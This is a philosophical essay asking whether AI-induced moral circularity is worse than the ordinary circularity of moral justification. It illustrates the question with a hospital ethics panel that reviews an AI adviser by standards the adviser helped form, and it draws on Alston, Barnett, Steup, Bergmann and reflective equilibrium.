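# Is moral circularity caused by AI advice worse than the ordinary circularity of moral justification?

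## The question, and what "circular" can mean

People ask AI systems moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, how much to tell a dying parent, or what a doctor owes a patient who refuses treatment. People also judge the answers, and developers use those judgments to correct the systems. If the judges have taken some of their own moral standards from the system they are judging, they are to some degree checking it against itself. Philosophers have long known of a similar difficulty, because everyone judges moral claims by convictions they got from sources such as parents, a religion or a legal tradition. The question is whether the AI version is worse, and in what way.

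Suppose a hospital group appoints a panel of nine people to decide hard moral cases. For a year the panel puts every case to the same AI adviser, reads its answer and reasons, debates, and decides. In one recurring kind of case, a patient learns that she carries a gene for a dangerous but treatable disease and forbids the doctors to tell her sister, who may carry it too. In January seven of the nine members would keep the secret. The adviser recommends telling the sister in case after case, and by December seven of the nine would tell her. The hospital group then asks the panel to review the adviser's answers and say whether its moral judgment needs correcting. The members read the answers about the sister and find them good.

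Nothing in this story shows that anything went wrong. The adviser may have been right about the sister, in which case the members learned something, or it may have been wrong and persuaded them of its mistaken view. But the December review could easily have the same result either way. This is AI-induced circularity, in which reviewers judge an adviser by moral standards that the adviser helped to form. Ordinary circularity is older and much broader. In it, moral justification depends on convictions people already hold, which come from upbringing, culture and earlier authorities.

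Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, calls for human oversight because training is still far from perfect. Any given model may turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and fix these before they spread. The company asks the model not to undermine this oversight even when the model is confident in its own reasoning. Oversight therefore depends heavily on the reviewers. Those with sound standards may catch a flaw that the model's own reasoning would never expose, but those whose standards already contain the flaw will approve it.

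Their verdicts also feed back into the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that developers commonly train language models on human feedback. In the simplest arrangement, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the panel's December verdicts go into training, next year's adviser will favour telling the sister at least as strongly as this year's does, and next year's panel will consult it.

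### Four things called circular

The complaint against the panel depends on what "circular" means, and the word has at least four meanings. In the crudest sense, an argument is circular if its conclusion is already among its premises. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls this logical circularity and points out that such an argument is valid, since p follows from p. But it establishes nothing, because anyone entitled to the premise already had the conclusion. A reviewer would be arguing this way if they wrote that the adviser's judgment is sound because the adviser is a sound judge, though few reviewers would write that.

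Beliefs can also support one another. The panel thinks that doctors should warn the partner of an infectious patient, and that they should warn the sister of a patient with a dangerous gene. Each belief gives the other some support, so a member who came to doubt one would have reason to reconsider the other. Many philosophers see no fault in this, and some think that all justification ultimately works this way.

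Epistemic circularity, Alston's own subject, is harder to spot. It means defending the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that same source. In his example, an investigator collects a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, checks each one, finds that 97 per cent were true, and concludes that sense perception is reliable. The argument is not logically circular, because the conclusion is not among the premises. But suppose one of the beliefs was that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. The investigator can check it only by looking, asking someone else to look, or looking at a photograph. Every premise of this track-record argument depends on perception in this way. Alston traces the problem to the situation of human beings, who cannot check such beliefs without using their senses. A creature with some non-sensory access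 to the garden could use the same premises without circularity.

Alston thinks the track-record argument can still support its conclusion, provided that a person can be justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her because it looks that way and nothing tells against it, without first proving that sight is reliable. The argument's premises can then be justified in the same way. But the argument cannot persuade someone who truly doubts perception, since that person will doubt the premises too. It also doesn't help distinguish good sources from bad ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later passage, from 1993, in which Alston concedes that a crystal-ball gazer could also say that if crystal balls are reliable, their record will show it. He writes that this is "to offer a stone instead of bread".

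Alston calls a source of belief basic when any otherwise good argument for its reliability must draw premises from that source. Perception, memory and reasoning are plausibly basic. A fuel gauge is not, which is why most readers find the mistake plainer in Jonathan Vogel's (2000) example of a driver named Roxanne. Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013) spreads the story over ten days. Roxanne's gauge happens to be accurate, but she has no reason to think so and no other way of telling how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the reading matched the tank. On the second day it reads a quarter, and she records another match in the same way. After ten days she has ten matches out of ten and concludes that her gauge is reliable.

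Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, traces the fault to the old rule that an inquiry that could not have counted against a claim cannot count in its favour. The rule can be stated using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Roxanne's method gives ten out of ten to a good gauge and also to a broken one whose needle wanders at random, so the ratio is 1 and her result is no evidence that the gauge works. She needs a separate check, such as a dipstick, although Titelbaum adds that philosophers who recommend an "independent" check of this sort say very little about what makes it independent.

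If everything the members believed about patients and their sisters came from the adviser, the December review would be no better than Roxanne's test. But real reviewers bring decades of moral experience, and two of the nine still disagree, so the review has some chance of going against the adviser. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about how large that chance is.

Barnett sets a blunter procedure beside Roxanne's. Raymond lands on an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question wrongly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger whether he is a knight, hears "yes", and believes him. A panel that simply asked the adviser whether its moral judgment was sound would be copying Raymond, and somebody in the room would probably object. It is much easier to slip into Roxanne's way of going on, where no single step looks odd and the question of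 reliability comes up only at the end. Barnett goes on to defend, with qualifications, the view that neither procedure has a special vice of its own. The mistake, he thinks, is to trust a source of unknown reliability on any matter at all, and its own reliability is only one such matter. Applied to the panel, this would move the trouble back from December to January, to the first time a member took the adviser's word without having grounds for it. (A member who weighed the adviser's reasons and found them good on other grounds did something different.)

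Finally, a circle can consist of causes rather than arguments, when the thing being judged shapes the judge. A teacher is in such a loop if her former pupils sit on the board that inspects her school, though they may still judge her harshly. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop of this kind for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task with little direction. They argue that long use of automation erodes the attention and critical skill that oversight requires. If developers train on the overseers' feedback, the poorer judgments can then enter the system and reinforce the poor oversight. Their position paper presents this loop as a possibility and concerns overseers' skill rather than their moral convictions, but the same structure applies to moral convictions. AI-induced circularity combines a causal loop with epistemic circularity, because the adviser helps to produce the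 standards that reviewers then treat as evidence about the adviser.

### The regress of reasons, and reflective equilibrium

An old argument suggests that it is hard to escape the circle by resting moral judgment on something firmer. A panel might say that the sister should be told because early treatment could save her life, and that this outweighs the patient's wishes because a life matters more than a secret. But the panel can then ask why a life matters more, and every answer invites another question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* distinguishes three responses by the shape of the chain of reasons. Foundationalists hold that the chain is finite and stops at a belief that needs no further reason, perhaps that it is wrong to let someone die to keep a secret. Infinitists hold that the chain never ends and never repeats. Coherentists, at least those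 who think in terms of chains, let it return to where it started.

*The Regress Problem*, a book chapter on the history of the puzzle, gives its traditional name as Agrippa's trilemma. Each of the three options has an obvious problem. Ending the chain of reasons at some point looks arbitrary to anyone who would not stop there. An endless chain seems to postpone the support forever, though infinitists deny that this is a real difficulty. Reasoning in a circle looks like begging the question, but coherentists answer that no belief supports itself alone, because the whole body of beliefs supports each one.

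Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in 1971, is the method of adjusting moral principles and judgments about cases to each other until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The method starts from considered judgments, which a person makes calmly, with adequate information and without a stake in the outcome. Rawls would also let people discard judgments in which they have little confidence. None of these criteria concerns where a judgment came from. A panel member in December may be well informed, calm, disinterested and confident in her judgment about the sister, and that judgment would meet every criterion whether it came from her grandmother or from the adviser.

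Narrow reflective equilibrium fits principles to the judgments people start with and allows only small corrections, so the result is a more consistent version of what they already believed. For example, the panel's members might agree in January that a doctor may not tell an employer, a neighbour or a journalist about a patient's illness. They settle on the principle that doctors disclose nothing without consent. One member has always thought that a patient's adult children are an exception, but cannot say why and drops the idea.

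In wide reflective equilibrium, everything is open to revision. The panel now compares its principle with rivals, for instance that doctors may disclose whatever is needed to prevent a death. It looks for the best arguments on each side and tests them on invented cases. It also brings in moral and non-moral background theories about what privacy is for, how often a warned relative gets treatment in time, and whether patients stop confiding in doctors who pass on what they are told. The members may give up a judgment they held firmly at the start, and Rawls allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically.

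The wide method also faces a circularity worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a contrived defence of the principle that nobody should be very badly off. Someone supports the principle with two theories. The first says that people should not be badly off through no choice of their own, and the second says that nobody is responsible for any choice. Asked why he believes the second theory, he replies that nobody should be very badly off, so the theories add no support to the principle. Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, therefore required background theories to draw on judgments other than the ones that support the principle. Some critics think this requirement is superfluous because anyone who contrived theories in this way would not be following the method at all.

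Most readers of Rawls take reflective equilibrium to be a coherentist method. Some find a modest foundationalism in it, because the deliberator's own considered judgments determine the outcome, and even the most elegant theory fails if the deliberator will not accept it. On both readings, the panel's conclusions depend on what its members are inclined to think.

### What "worse" could mean

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), which treats the benefits of AI advice along with its risks, requires any claim that AI advice makes something worse to specify the baseline, the people affected and the institutions around them. For the panel, the right baseline is nine people whose views came from families, schools, churches and professional codes, because everyone has been influenced by someone.

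"Worse" might mean that the resulting beliefs are less justified. The members' December view about the sister would then have weaker support than a view they had absorbed from, say, the ethics of the medical profession. This claim is about the evidence and reasons for the December view, so it could hold even if that view were true.

"Worse" might instead mean that a fault is harder to notice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI systems can weaken people's hold on their own beliefs and values, distinguishes moral learning from adopting values that are not one's own. It counts a change of mind as learning when the user reflects on the AI system's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents his or her own values. It also excuses a change that follows naturally from the correction of a factual mistake. These criteria are sensible,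 and researchers need something like them to sort conversations. But thoroughly successful influence would also make a user feel that the new view is his or her own, so a user could meet the standard for learning without having learned anything.

Or the fault might be harder to undo. Somebody may spot an error about the sister in the second year, but by then the hospital group has written it into policy, the members have trained their successors, and a new adviser has learned from their verdicts. The extreme case is lock-in, in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge. An error can be hard to undo even when it is easy to see. For example, people may recognize that a law is bad and still struggle to change it.

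According to the parity reply, AI-induced circularity is no worse than ordinary circularity because all moral judgments rely on circular justification. Those who reject this reply point to four features of an AI adviser. The first is speed, meaning how quickly it can change people's views compared with how quickly anyone can correct them. The second is centralization, since many people may consult the same adviser. *The social consequences of AI delegation* raises the concern that a few developers could nudge the values of whole populations. The third is optimization, since developers train advisers to give answers that people approve of. The fourth is self-review, since the adviser is allegedly judged by standards it has shaped. A feature may matter for one meaning of "worse" and hardly at all for the others. Speed, for example, affects how hard an error is to undo, but a belief acquired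 in a week is not for that reason less justified than one acquired over thirty years.

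## The reply that moral judgment was circular long before AI

A defender of the parity reply would start with the panel in January, before anyone had consulted the adviser. Seven of the nine members wanted to keep the patient's secret. If someone had asked them to check that view, they would have compared it with their other beliefs about loyalty, privacy and the duties of doctors, and they had learned most of those from other people. The circle was already there, and the adviser merely joined a long list of influences. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

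1. People can test a moral judgment only against other moral judgments, together with whatever facts bear on the case.
2. The judgments they use for the test come largely from parents, teachers, religion and the surrounding culture.
3. This origin does not by itself make all of those judgments unjustified.
4. Taking moral judgments from an AI adviser is dependence of the same kind.
5. So taking them from an AI adviser does not by itself make a reviewer's judgments unjustified.

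Philosophers have defended the first three steps at length, usually against doubts about culture and upbringing that are much older than AI advisers. The fourth step extends their work to AI advice, which they were not discussing, and most of the reply's problems are in that step.

### Testing one moral judgment by another

Facts alone cannot test moral judgments. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, holds that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so people have little choice but to appeal to human judgment of some kind. Suppose the panel learns that nine in ten carriers of the dangerous gene live to old age if they get early treatment. That figure matters a great deal to a member who already thinks doctors should prevent avoidable deaths even if they must break a confidence, but a member who thinks a patient's secret belongs to the patient can accept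 the same figure and still vote to keep the secret.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, a handbook chapter on the method, begin by observing that nobody enters ethical inquiry without convictions. Their imaginary inquirer, Oona, wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She starts with six convictions, among them that hard work deserves a reward and that no one should suffer poverty when there is enough for everyone. She considers two principles. One would maximize total well-being, and the other would secure fair access to social advantage and let people keep what they deserve under rules that most benefit the worst off. The first fits her belief in taxing the rich to give everyone a good life but conflicts with her belief about hard work. The second fits better overall, so she adopts it and adjusts several of her convictions to match. At each step she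 relies on things she already believed or came to find plausible. She also found both principles by listening to podcasts, and hardly anyone would think this undermines her conclusion.

Nelson Goodman, whose work on logic influenced Rawls, described a similar circularity in rules of inference. People amend a rule if it allows an inference they will not accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they will not amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular but called the circle virtuous.

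Alston gives a more general reason for tolerating circularity. Even arguments that the senses are reliable because they lead to successful predictions, or because observers agree, have the problem he found in the track-record argument, since someone has to look or listen to collect the evidence. He then imagines a person who wants to defend a belief and every premise behind it by argument, taking nothing for granted. To show that he is justified in believing there is a tree in front of him, this person cites a principle about beliefs that come from sight. To defend that principle, he needs the reliability of sight, which is what he set out to establish, so his argument is logically circular.

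Starting from another source only delays this, because the argument soon leads back to a basic source or to one the person has already used. Alston concludes that no belief of any kind can have what he calls full reflective justification. His argument assumes that a way of forming beliefs can justify them only if it is reliable. The result doesn't trouble him, because it puts no limit on what people can know or be justified in believing. So a critic can't dismiss the panel members' moral judgments merely because the members can't defend all of them from scratch, since even an ordinary belief about a tree would fail the same demand.

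This is good support for the first step, with some reservations. Alston's list of plausibly basic sources does not include moral judgment. The parity reply depends on adding it, and a sceptic about morality will refuse to do so. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) also argues that Alston had good reason for the unease he sometimes showed about circular arguments, and that his view of them has more serious drawbacks than he realized.

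Alston also allows that any particular assumption can perhaps be "disengaged and successfully argued for", and denies only that people can do this for all their assumptions at once. An AI adviser is a particular source, and asking reviewers to check it by other means demands far less than asking them to check everything they believe. A defender of parity can answer that a grandmother, a priest or a professional code is a particular source too, and that people question each of these with the help of the others. That seems right, and so far it gives no reason to think AI advice is worse. But the comparison then depends on how much a reviewer can still draw on other sources after a year of consulting one adviser.

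### Convictions with a history

The second step, about parents and culture, is often the start of an attack on moral judgment. Szutta (2013) discusses D. W. Haslett's version in *Metoda refleksyjnej równowagi. Część II*, the second article in a Polish series defending reflective equilibrium. Haslett thought that considered judgments, unlike scientific observations, merely reflect upbringing, religion and culture. If that is so, putting them in order adds nothing, and the method is viciously circular. Richard Brandt and Peter Singer made similar attacks on the starting judgments.

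Szutta answers that people acquire most of their beliefs about the physical world in the same way. They learn about the earth, the cosmos and the microscopic world from teachers and books, often uncritically. Some of what earlier generations passed on was false, such as the belief that the earth is flat, and some was the product of manipulation. Yet nobody infers from this that beliefs about the physical world are untrustworthy in general. To discredit a whole class of beliefs, a critic has to show that they are fundamentally unreliable or that no one could justify them, not just that many people accepted them without question.

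Haslett answered the comparison with science by pointing out that a scientific theory starts from observations but also predicts new ones, and gains support when those predictions come true. This makes the process more like a spiral than a circle. Szutta replies that moral theories try to evaluate actions rather than predict them, so it is no fault in them that they predict nothing. This is a fair defence of ethics, but it leaves a problem for the parity reply, because moral errors may be harder to discover than scientific ones. A student who learns false chemistry may find out when an experiment fails, but a panel member who learns a false view about the sister has no such experiment, although she might notice that patients have stopped confiding in their doctors. This is true whether the false view came from her grandmother or from the adviser, so it doesn't count against AI in particular.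 It does suggest that moral errors can last a long time whatever their source, and that people depend heavily on having other sources to check them against.

Szutta also points to moral beliefs that turn up in almost every culture, which is hard to explain if each culture invented its own. He draws on John Bolender's theory that quick moral intuitions come from inborn mechanisms that work without any upbringing, and that slower reasoning can then correct these intuitions. (Szutta thinks the theory leaves out the understanding that lets people judge an intuition rather than just obey it.) If Bolender is right, the word "largely" in the second step matters, because some moral convictions do not come from culture. That would help the December review, since every member would bring to it something the adviser had not supplied. But it may not help much, because the beliefs that nearly all cultures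 share are broad ones, for instance that people should not kill without a serious reason or make the innocent suffer. The panel agreed on those but disagreed about whether a doctor may break a confidence to warn a relative, and on that question the members had to rely on beliefs that vary a good deal from one place to another.

A separate literature covers what people should do when they learn where a belief came from. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, starts with the familiar accusation that someone believes a thing only because she is a liberal, a Christian, an American or a woman. Such an influence is irrelevant in that it seems to have nothing to do with whether the belief is true. In a stock example, a philosopher realizes that she would probably reject her favourite doctrine if she had gone to a different graduate school, where equally clever people read the same arguments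 and mostly disagreed with it. Vavova observes that these influences are so common that people have responded to them in opposite ways. Some worry that many of our beliefs are unjustified. Others doubt the worry because the influences are so common, and treat it as one more version of a general scepticism that would undermine all our beliefs.

Anyone who makes the parity reply is in effect joining the second camp. If every conviction has a history, having one can't be a flaw, but some histories may still be better than others. Suppose three members of the panel find out why they wanted to keep the patient's secret. One learned the view from a teacher who had spent thirty years on such cases and had listened to the families on both sides. Another learned it in a training course that, she now discovers, the hospital's lawyers wrote to avoid being sued. The third copied the first colleague she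 worked with.

The member who took the lawyers' course has the clearest reason to worry. The lawyers would have taught her to keep the secret whether or not keeping it was right, so their teaching is no evidence that it is right (in the terms of the last section, the likelihood ratio is 1). She may still have other grounds for the view, in which case she need not abandon it. The member with the experienced teacher is better placed, because the teacher's view might have changed if the cases had counted against it.

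Oona does some of the same sorting in her own reasoning. One of her six convictions is that the economic system of the United States is unjust. She sets it aside because she suspects that it comes from envy of the very rich, or from not really understanding how the economy works. She still relies on her other convictions, though they also have origins. So the ordinary method already lets people discount a belief because of its history, and it would be odd to exempt beliefs that came from an AI adviser.

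Many cases will fall in between. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls them gray cases, where learning about an influence on a belief gives a person cause for worry but does not justify her in giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that she then has a reason to address the worry, so the discovery matters even if she keeps the belief. The panel in December looks like a gray case. The members who changed their minds had read and debated arguments, and it would be rash to tell them to return to their January views. Yet they know that their change followed a year of advice from one source, which gives them a reason to look further before they approve that source. Even if the parity reply succeeds completely, it does not remove this reason. At most it shows that people who grew up in a single tradition have a similar reason to look beyond it.

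### What reflection can do with a bad start

Defenders of reflective equilibrium also answer the worry about origins by arguing that reflection can repair some of the damage. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) discuss an objection they call "garbage in, garbage out". Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had pointed out that some people commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting black at roulette because red has come up several times running. Such people might adopt a general rule that permits the inference. Their rule and their judgments would then agree, and both would seem justified by the method's standard.

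Beisbart and Brun reply, in part, that the critics expect too much. No method of justification can turn arbitrary starting beliefs into sensible ones. People can fairly expect a method to help them find and correct their own mistakes, and the wide version of reflective equilibrium offers such help. For example, probability theory is an obvious background theory for anyone thinking about roulette, and someone who accepts it has a reason to drop the gambler's fallacy. Beisbart and Brun also want people to use theories about the sources of their beliefs, so that they know when to rely on memory, testimony or intuition.

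A reviewer could use this last resource against an AI adviser. If researchers found that systems of its kind tend to undervalue privacy, she could be suspicious of her new enthusiasm for disclosure. The possibility of such corrections from inside the circle is a real strength of the parity reply. But she can correct only for influences she knows about. Kauppinen and Hirvelä distinguish versions of the method that filter out what a person believes distorts her judgment from versions that filter out what in fact distorts it. A person can knowingly apply only the first kind of filter, and a member who thinks she worked out her view of the sister for herself has no reason to apply it to that view.

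Knowing about a bias may not be enough either. Knight's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the method reports that Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) found that the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. The entry suggests that psychological theories can reveal such effects so that people can compensate, for example by rereading the cases in a different order. This is sensible advice, though the study makes it hard to believe that people will compensate just by thinking harder.

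Reflection also needs beliefs that already have some credibility. Agreement among a person's beliefs can't be enough to justify them, because she could reach it in absurd ways. Szutta recalls Brandt's suggestion of running the method backwards, so that in every conflict a person throws out the belief she is more sure of. She might end up with a consistent set of beliefs and no reason to hold any of them. Beisbart and Brun accept the point and hold that coherence can increase the credibility that beliefs already have but cannot create it. Some of the beliefs a person ends up with must have credibility of their own, even if it is too little to justify them without support from the others.

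Beisbart and Brun argue that ordinary moral convictions have some credibility because people generally reason from what they take to be credible, and a normal person's sense of what is credible tracks real credibility reasonably well. They add that everyone except a sceptic has to assume something like this. The third step of the parity argument, which says that an ordinary upbringing leaves at least some moral judgments justified, therefore depends on the assumption that normal people can tell reasonably well what deserves belief. Before extending that step to the panel, we have to ask whether its members can still do this after a year with the adviser. If the adviser has improved their ability, the argument succeeds, and their judgments may even be better justified than ordinary ones. If it has weakened or distorted that ability, the members have lost what made ordinary circularity tolerable.

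Knight defends the method on the condition that people consider others' moral judgments before trusting their own, and that they seek out available experiences that might offset the biases of their upbringing. His example is a white middle-class man who watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women, which could help correct his biases even if it contained no philosophy. Knight still leaves the final decision to the individual, because what a society agrees on may owe a lot to self-interest, historical accident and brute strength. Most people meet part of his condition without trying, because they have colleagues, in-laws and neighbours who disagree with them. The panel's members presumably do too, but they spent the year reading the same adviser's advice on the cases they were appointed to decide.

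### Judging a witness by his testimony

So far the argument has defended people who judge by convictions they acquired in ordinary ways. The panel's practice is more suspicious, because it judges the adviser by what the adviser taught. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* (Steup 2013) gives the best defence of that practice. Steup goes further than Alston, who discusses basic sources. Steup thinks that if epistemic circularity were always vicious, nobody could argue well that anything is reliable, not even a car. Some circular reasoning about reliability must therefore be acceptable, and the task is to say which.

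Steup describes two bad ways of using a source to confirm its own reliability. One is to consult a crystal ball about whether it is reliable, which is foolish because the ball is so clearly unreliable. The other is to call a witness reliable solely because he says he is, which Steup calls dogmatic. But when a witness provides a rich body of testimony, Steup thinks a listener can examine it critically to gauge how reliable the witness is, and he calls this benign.

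In a courtroom, for example, a witness who describes a burglary for three hours gives the jury many details to compare. He may contradict himself about where a van was, or remember a moonlit street on a night the jurors know was overcast. If he does neither in three hours, they have some reason to believe him, and much of that reason comes from his own testimony.

The panel could treat its adviser in the same way. Suppose the members write pairs of cases that differ only in something that should not matter, such as whether the relative at risk is a sister or a brother. Suppose also that the probability of matching answers on every pair is 0.9 for a sound adviser and 0.1 for an erratic one. If all the answers match, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is good evidence that the adviser is not erratic. This evidence comes only from the adviser's answers and the panel's own view of which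 differences matter.

The same test cannot detect a steady bias. An adviser that always gives too little weight to privacy would favour telling the brother as readily as the sister, so it would give matching answers with a probability of about 0.9, the same as a sound adviser, and the ratio between the two would be 1. To catch a steady bias, the members need to examine the adviser's reasons. For example, it may have written that warned relatives almost always seek treatment, when a nurse on the panel has seen many of them do nothing. A long record of advice touches on many matters that people can check elsewhere, so it is much better evidence of reliability than a bare claim to be reliable.

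Both tests draw on something the adviser did not provide. Jurors learned about vans, weather and how people behave when they lie long before they met the witness. The nurse knows about the relatives from her work. Even the paired cases require the members to decide which differences should not matter. They can decide this for themselves about brothers and sisters. But if the adviser taught them that a sister's claim to be told is quite unlike an employer's, they may never think to pair those two cases, and a mistake about them would stay hidden. Steup's benign case therefore gives good support for judging an adviser partly by what it taught, but little for judging it by that alone. The panel's actual review was not very close to the benign case, because the members stopped once they saw that the adviser's verdicts about the sister agreed with their own.

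A defender of parity might cite the ventilator as a precedent, since machines were changing moral standards long before any of them gave advice. Before mechanical ventilators, a patient who stopped breathing was soon dead by any standard. Ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had ceased to function, and doctors and lawyers came to accept the loss of all brain function as a form of death. People now judge when it is right to switch a ventilator off partly by a standard that ventilators prompted, yet few would call their judgments worthless for that reason. So a technology can change the standards by which people assess its use and still leave them able to assess it. The precedent is less helpful for defending AI advice, because ventilators only created the question, and people answered it by arguing with one another, without any arguments from the machine.

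### From "not unjustified" to "no worse"

If all five steps are sound, they show that dependence on an AI adviser does not by itself make a reviewer's moral judgments unjustified. The parity reply makes a stronger claim, that AI-induced circularity is no worse than the ordinary kind. To support that claim, a defender would have to add that all circles which leave a judgment with some justification leave it with the same amount. That is very hard to believe. Steup's distinction between a listener who examines testimony and one who trusts a witness because the witness says he is honest makes sense only if some circles are better than others. Beisbart and Brun likewise treat reflective equilibrium as a matter of degree.

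The fourth step has a similar weakness, because it depends on what "of the same kind" means. Taking a view from an adviser and taking one from a grandmother are both ways of relying on someone or something else for a moral belief. If the phrase means only that, the step is true but of little help in judging which reliance is safer. If it means that the two are alike in every way that affects how well people can find their mistakes, the step assumes what the critics deny. They claim that speed, centralization, optimization and self-review make a difference here, and a general argument about circles can't show they are wrong.

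The argument also addresses only whether beliefs are justified, which is one of the three things that "worse" could mean. Someone could accept every step and still hold that an AI adviser's errors are harder to notice or undo than a tradition's.

The critics' comparison, however, depends on which kind of ordinary circularity they have in mind. The term covers both a child whose parents, teachers and friends disagree about nearly everything and a child in a sect that forbids outside books and punishes questions. The second child gets her convictions from one source, which also teaches her how to judge that source. Even if a single AI adviser is worse than the first upbringing, it may not be worse than the second, and many people have grown up somewhere between the two.

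## The charge that the adviser supplies the standards by which it is judged

If somebody asks the child who grew up in the sect whether it is a good church, she will judge by what it taught her and probably say yes, so the questioner will learn very little from her answer. Critics of the parity reply can make the same complaint about the December review. The hospital group asked the panel whether the adviser's moral judgment was sound, not whether doctors should tell the sister, and at least five of the nine members answered by a standard they had come to hold during a year of the adviser's advice.

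The charge is one of self-review, meaning that the adviser is judged by standards it shaped. Ordinary circularity does not always involve self-review. A woman who tests an opinion about white lies against what her parents taught her is judging only the opinion. It becomes self-review if she uses what they taught her to judge whether they were good moral guides.

### Asking a man whether he is honest

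Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to use reasoning to prove that reason is reliable. He compared it to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on circularity explains the comparison, an honest man would say that he was honest, and so would a liar. If both are certain to say it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer is worthless. (Not all reasoning from a source to its own reliability is this bad, and *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that some of it is benign when people do it critically.)

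Reid still thought people should trust reason. He took it as a first principle that human faculties are reliable, which people know directly rather than by inference. Alston later defended a similar trust on practical grounds. Nobody can look into a question without some way of forming beliefs, and people could give up perception or reasoning only with extreme difficulty, if at all. Any replacement would be no better, since it would also lack a non-circular defence.

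These excuses do not apply to an AI adviser. The panel's members formed views on hard cases without one until January, and they could stop consulting it tomorrow. They would still have their senses, their memories, their ability to reason and whatever moral sense they had before. A defender of parity might answer that after three generations of using such advisers, a society would find them as hard to give up as its inherited morality. That may be so, but the panel has used its adviser for one year, and the hospital group is asking early enough to avoid that dependence.

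### When a source is in doubt

Michael Bergmann (2004) distinguished benign epistemic circularity, where the source is not in doubt, from malignant circularity, where it is. This helps to explain why Reid's procedure seems absurd while everyday trust in one's own eyes does not. Suppose an electrician has never had reason to question his colour vision. He does nothing wrong by relying on it all day, or by reflecting that it has served him well, although he can hardly review its record without using it. If a medical test then suggests that he confuses red with green, he cannot settle the matter by noting that a green wire looks green to him, because that judgment is now in doubt too.

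This happens even if the electrician has only considered whether his colour vision is bad and suspended judgment. In a later version, from 2006, Bergmann also counted doubts that a person ought to have but doesn't. This matters for the panel because people who have come to agree with an adviser may feel no doubt about it.

*Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), a discussion of Bergmann's view, describes his concession that circular beliefs cannot answer a person's doubts about her own faculties. Bergmann's defence is that people rarely need them to, because they do not have such doubts. This is plausible for sight and memory, but much less so for nine people whom a hospital group has just asked whether an adviser's moral judgment needs correcting. They cannot review the adviser while taking its soundness for granted, so the review itself puts the adviser in doubt. The members' agreement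 with the adviser may have been harmless in June, when they were only deciding cases, but in December they are using it to answer a doubt about the adviser itself.

Someone might object that people can open a question without having a reason to doubt their current answer. People go for routine eye tests while still trusting their eyes. Similarly, while the review takes place, the members can go on believing, perhaps justifiably, that doctors should tell the sister.

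This seems right, but it does not help the review much. An optician checks a patient's reading against a chart she already knows, rather than asking him whether he read it correctly. Likewise, the hospital group can leave the members' moral beliefs alone and still refuse to judge the adviser by the beliefs that came from it. The charge of self-review is therefore fairly narrow. It concerns how much evidence the panel's approval provides about the adviser, and it leaves open whether the panel is right about the sister.

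### Whether circularity is the fault

Barnett would say that even this narrow charge misidentifies the error. He thinks Roxanne, the driver who checks her fuel gauge by its own readings, goes wrong on the first day, when she believes a gauge she has no reason to trust. Many philosophers would instead accept her belief on the first day that the tank is full and reject only her conclusion on the tenth day that the gauge is reliable. Barnett argues against them that no step between that belief and that conclusion is a plausible place for the error.

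Suppose she is justified in believing that the tank is full. She can see that the gauge reads "full", and it follows that the reading is correct, so she can hardly refuse to believe that it is. The same reasoning on the other nine days gives her ten correct readings out of ten. If she is justified in believing that the gauge has this record, it is hard to see how she could reasonably avoid concluding that it is reliable.

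Some philosophers reply that a valid inference does not always give a person a new reason to believe its conclusion. For example, a woman who sees a red wall cannot learn that it is not a white wall under a red lamp just by inferring this from its redness. Barnett grants that the example is plausible. But on this account, she was justified in believing that the wall was red only if she already had some other reason to think there was no red lamp. In the same way, Roxanne would need some other reason to think that the gauge was correct, and she has none. Barnett concludes that a person may trust a source's testimony only if she already has justification for thinking the source reliable.

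By this argument, if the panel's members are justified in December in believing that doctors should tell the sister, and they can see that the adviser recommended telling her, then they are justified in believing that the adviser was right about her. A critic cannot coherently allow them the first belief and forbid the second, so any fault in their conclusion about the adviser was already in their belief about the sister.

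But the hospital group wanted new information from the review, and Barnett's argument gives it no reason to think it got any. Some members may have had good grounds for trusting the adviser in January, such as its record on cases where everyone knew the answer, but their approval in December adds nothing to those grounds. Other members may have had no such grounds, in which case their approval is unsupported. Only members who weighed the adviser's reasons against their own convictions can add new information, so the review's value depends on how many did this and how much of their own judgment they used.

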